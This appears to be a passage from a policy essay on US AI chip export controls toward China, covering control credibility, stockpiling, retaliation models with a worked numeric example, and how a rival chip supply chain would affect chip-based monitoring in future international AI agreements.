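A target of restrictions builds its own alternatives because of what it expects to lose later, as the memory-chip maker YMTC did. A restricting state that still wants to sell some chips therefore has to convince buyers that it will keep selling them. CNAS (2025) recommends that Washington say which security controls are non-negotiable and apply them predictably. CSIS warns that controls lose credibility when they become part of a trade war.

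Updating controls on a regular schedule does not by itself prevent stockpiling. From October 2022, the Commerce Department updated its chip controls every year "like clockwork", according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Those updates mostly tightened the rules, so Chinese buyers learned to stock up before the next one. Advance notice of a ban encourages stockpiling even more, as Samsung's rush of memory shipments in December 2024 showed.

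The state should therefore be predictable about which sales it will keep allowing and give as little notice as possible of which it will stop. For example, it could promise that chips below a limit set by a published formula would stay legal to sell for five years. The SCALE Act's 110% limit would work as the formula, since it can rise as Chinese chips improve without a new political decision each time.

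Such a promise may still not convince Beijing. Congress can repeal a law, presidents have traded chip rules for rare earths, and a promise made after several reversals is less credible than the same promise would have been in 2022. Buyers' purchases would show whether they believed it. Companies that trusted the schedule would sign long contracts for the permitted chips, while those that didn't would hoard them before every review.

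### How tight the controls should be once security counts

Export controls usually make the country that imposes them poorer. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year of a complete separation from China. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion and firms in mainland China about $9 billion. The estimate is far above the cost of the AI chip controls because it covers all chips and assumes a total break.

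Lam and Santacreu (2025), in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, ask when a country should accept the costs of technology controls without waiting for allies. Their model covers trade, growth and cross-border technology licensing, and political hostility makes a foreign licensee more likely to break its contract. In the model, a government that cares only about its people's consumption has no reason to impose controls. Controls can be worth their cost if the government also values national security, measured as technological leadership over the rival.

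The October 2025 version of *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* adds that if tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy is stricter than free trade but less strict than a full ban.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a full ban is worth 80 to the restricting state after its own economic costs, and a half-strength control is worth 40. Retaliation would subtract 60 from either value. Its probability is the square of the control's strength, so it is 25% at half strength and 100% under a full ban.

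| Strength of the control | Gain before retaliation | Expected cost of retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Two-thirds | 53 | 27 | 27 |
| Full ban | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The best control here is two-thirds of a full ban, but if retaliation cost only 30, a full ban would be best. The best level of control therefore depends heavily on the size of the retaliation, which China's rare earth licences have shown can be large.

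Lam and Santacreu's model supports a partial control, while in the earlier game any control between the trigger level and near-complete denial is a mistake. These results seem to conflict because the models include different harms. Lam and Santacreu include retaliation, which grows smoothly with the strength of the control. The game includes a substitute, which the target starts building once the control reaches the trigger level. Together, the models suggest that a moderate control can be right if it stays below that level. Once the target is building a substitute anyway, as China is, the substitute is no longer a reason for moderation, but retaliation still is.

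The middle result needs caution because the abstract of the February 2026 revision of *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* no longer mentions the middle optimum, though it keeps the finding that only the value of technological leadership justifies controls. The paper's July abstract doesn't discuss export controls.

### What a second supply chain would do to later agreements

Neither model accounts for the possibility that restrictions could make chips less useful for controlling AI by encouraging separate supply chains. Governments may one day want to limit AI development, or to check that others are limiting it. Chips could help them do so, because a few companies in a few countries now make nearly all advanced ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that large computing clusters are also hard to hide, and that chips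 are easier to count and withhold than data or software. The paper lists the incentive to build separate supply chains among the risks of using chips as a means of control.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest case for limiting which countries can make AI chips. Barnett imagines an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and tracks every new chip from the factory. Tracking would be much harder if many countries could make the chips, and Barnett thinks that change would be difficult to reverse. The proposals include export controls on chipmaking tools, selling those tools only to countries likely to accept inspection, and requiring chips to prove their location in order to work.

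A restriction that spurs a rival's chip industry can do harm even if the rival never catches up. Some monitoring devices still need years of research, and governments can require them only while they have power over the chipmakers, so the research must be finished before they lose that power (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

The harm a Chinese supply chain would do depends on who else gets one. Any serious agreement would need China's consent even if China still bought all its chips abroad, and with that consent inspectors could watch its few advanced factories as well as those in Taiwan. Chinese sales of chips or tools to many other countries would be a bigger problem, because each buyer might have to accept inspectors too.

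Smuggling does more immediate damage. Barnett says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. Smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough for six runs of 100,000 chips, and few official records show where they are. Rented chips, by contrast, sit in known data centres whose owners can check what customers do. Someone who cares mainly about future agreements should therefore worry more about smuggling than about renting, and might even prefer that Chinese firms rent.

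Some critics think this kind of control won't last. Milton Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require control of nearly all computers. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given model needs. Barnett cites estimates of a 3- to 60-fold reduction each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. A concentrated supply chain would help an agreement made soon much more than one made in the 2030s.

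*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes using the chip supply as leverage while it lasts. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that regulate frontier AI would sell the best chips only to other countries that regulate it. China could get looser controls in return for verifiable assurances, an exchange that today's rules don't offer. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but have no effective regulation of frontier AI, might object.

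The offer is worth something to Beijing only while foreign chips are much better than Chinese ones. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei will trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, Washington still has a few years to make the offer.
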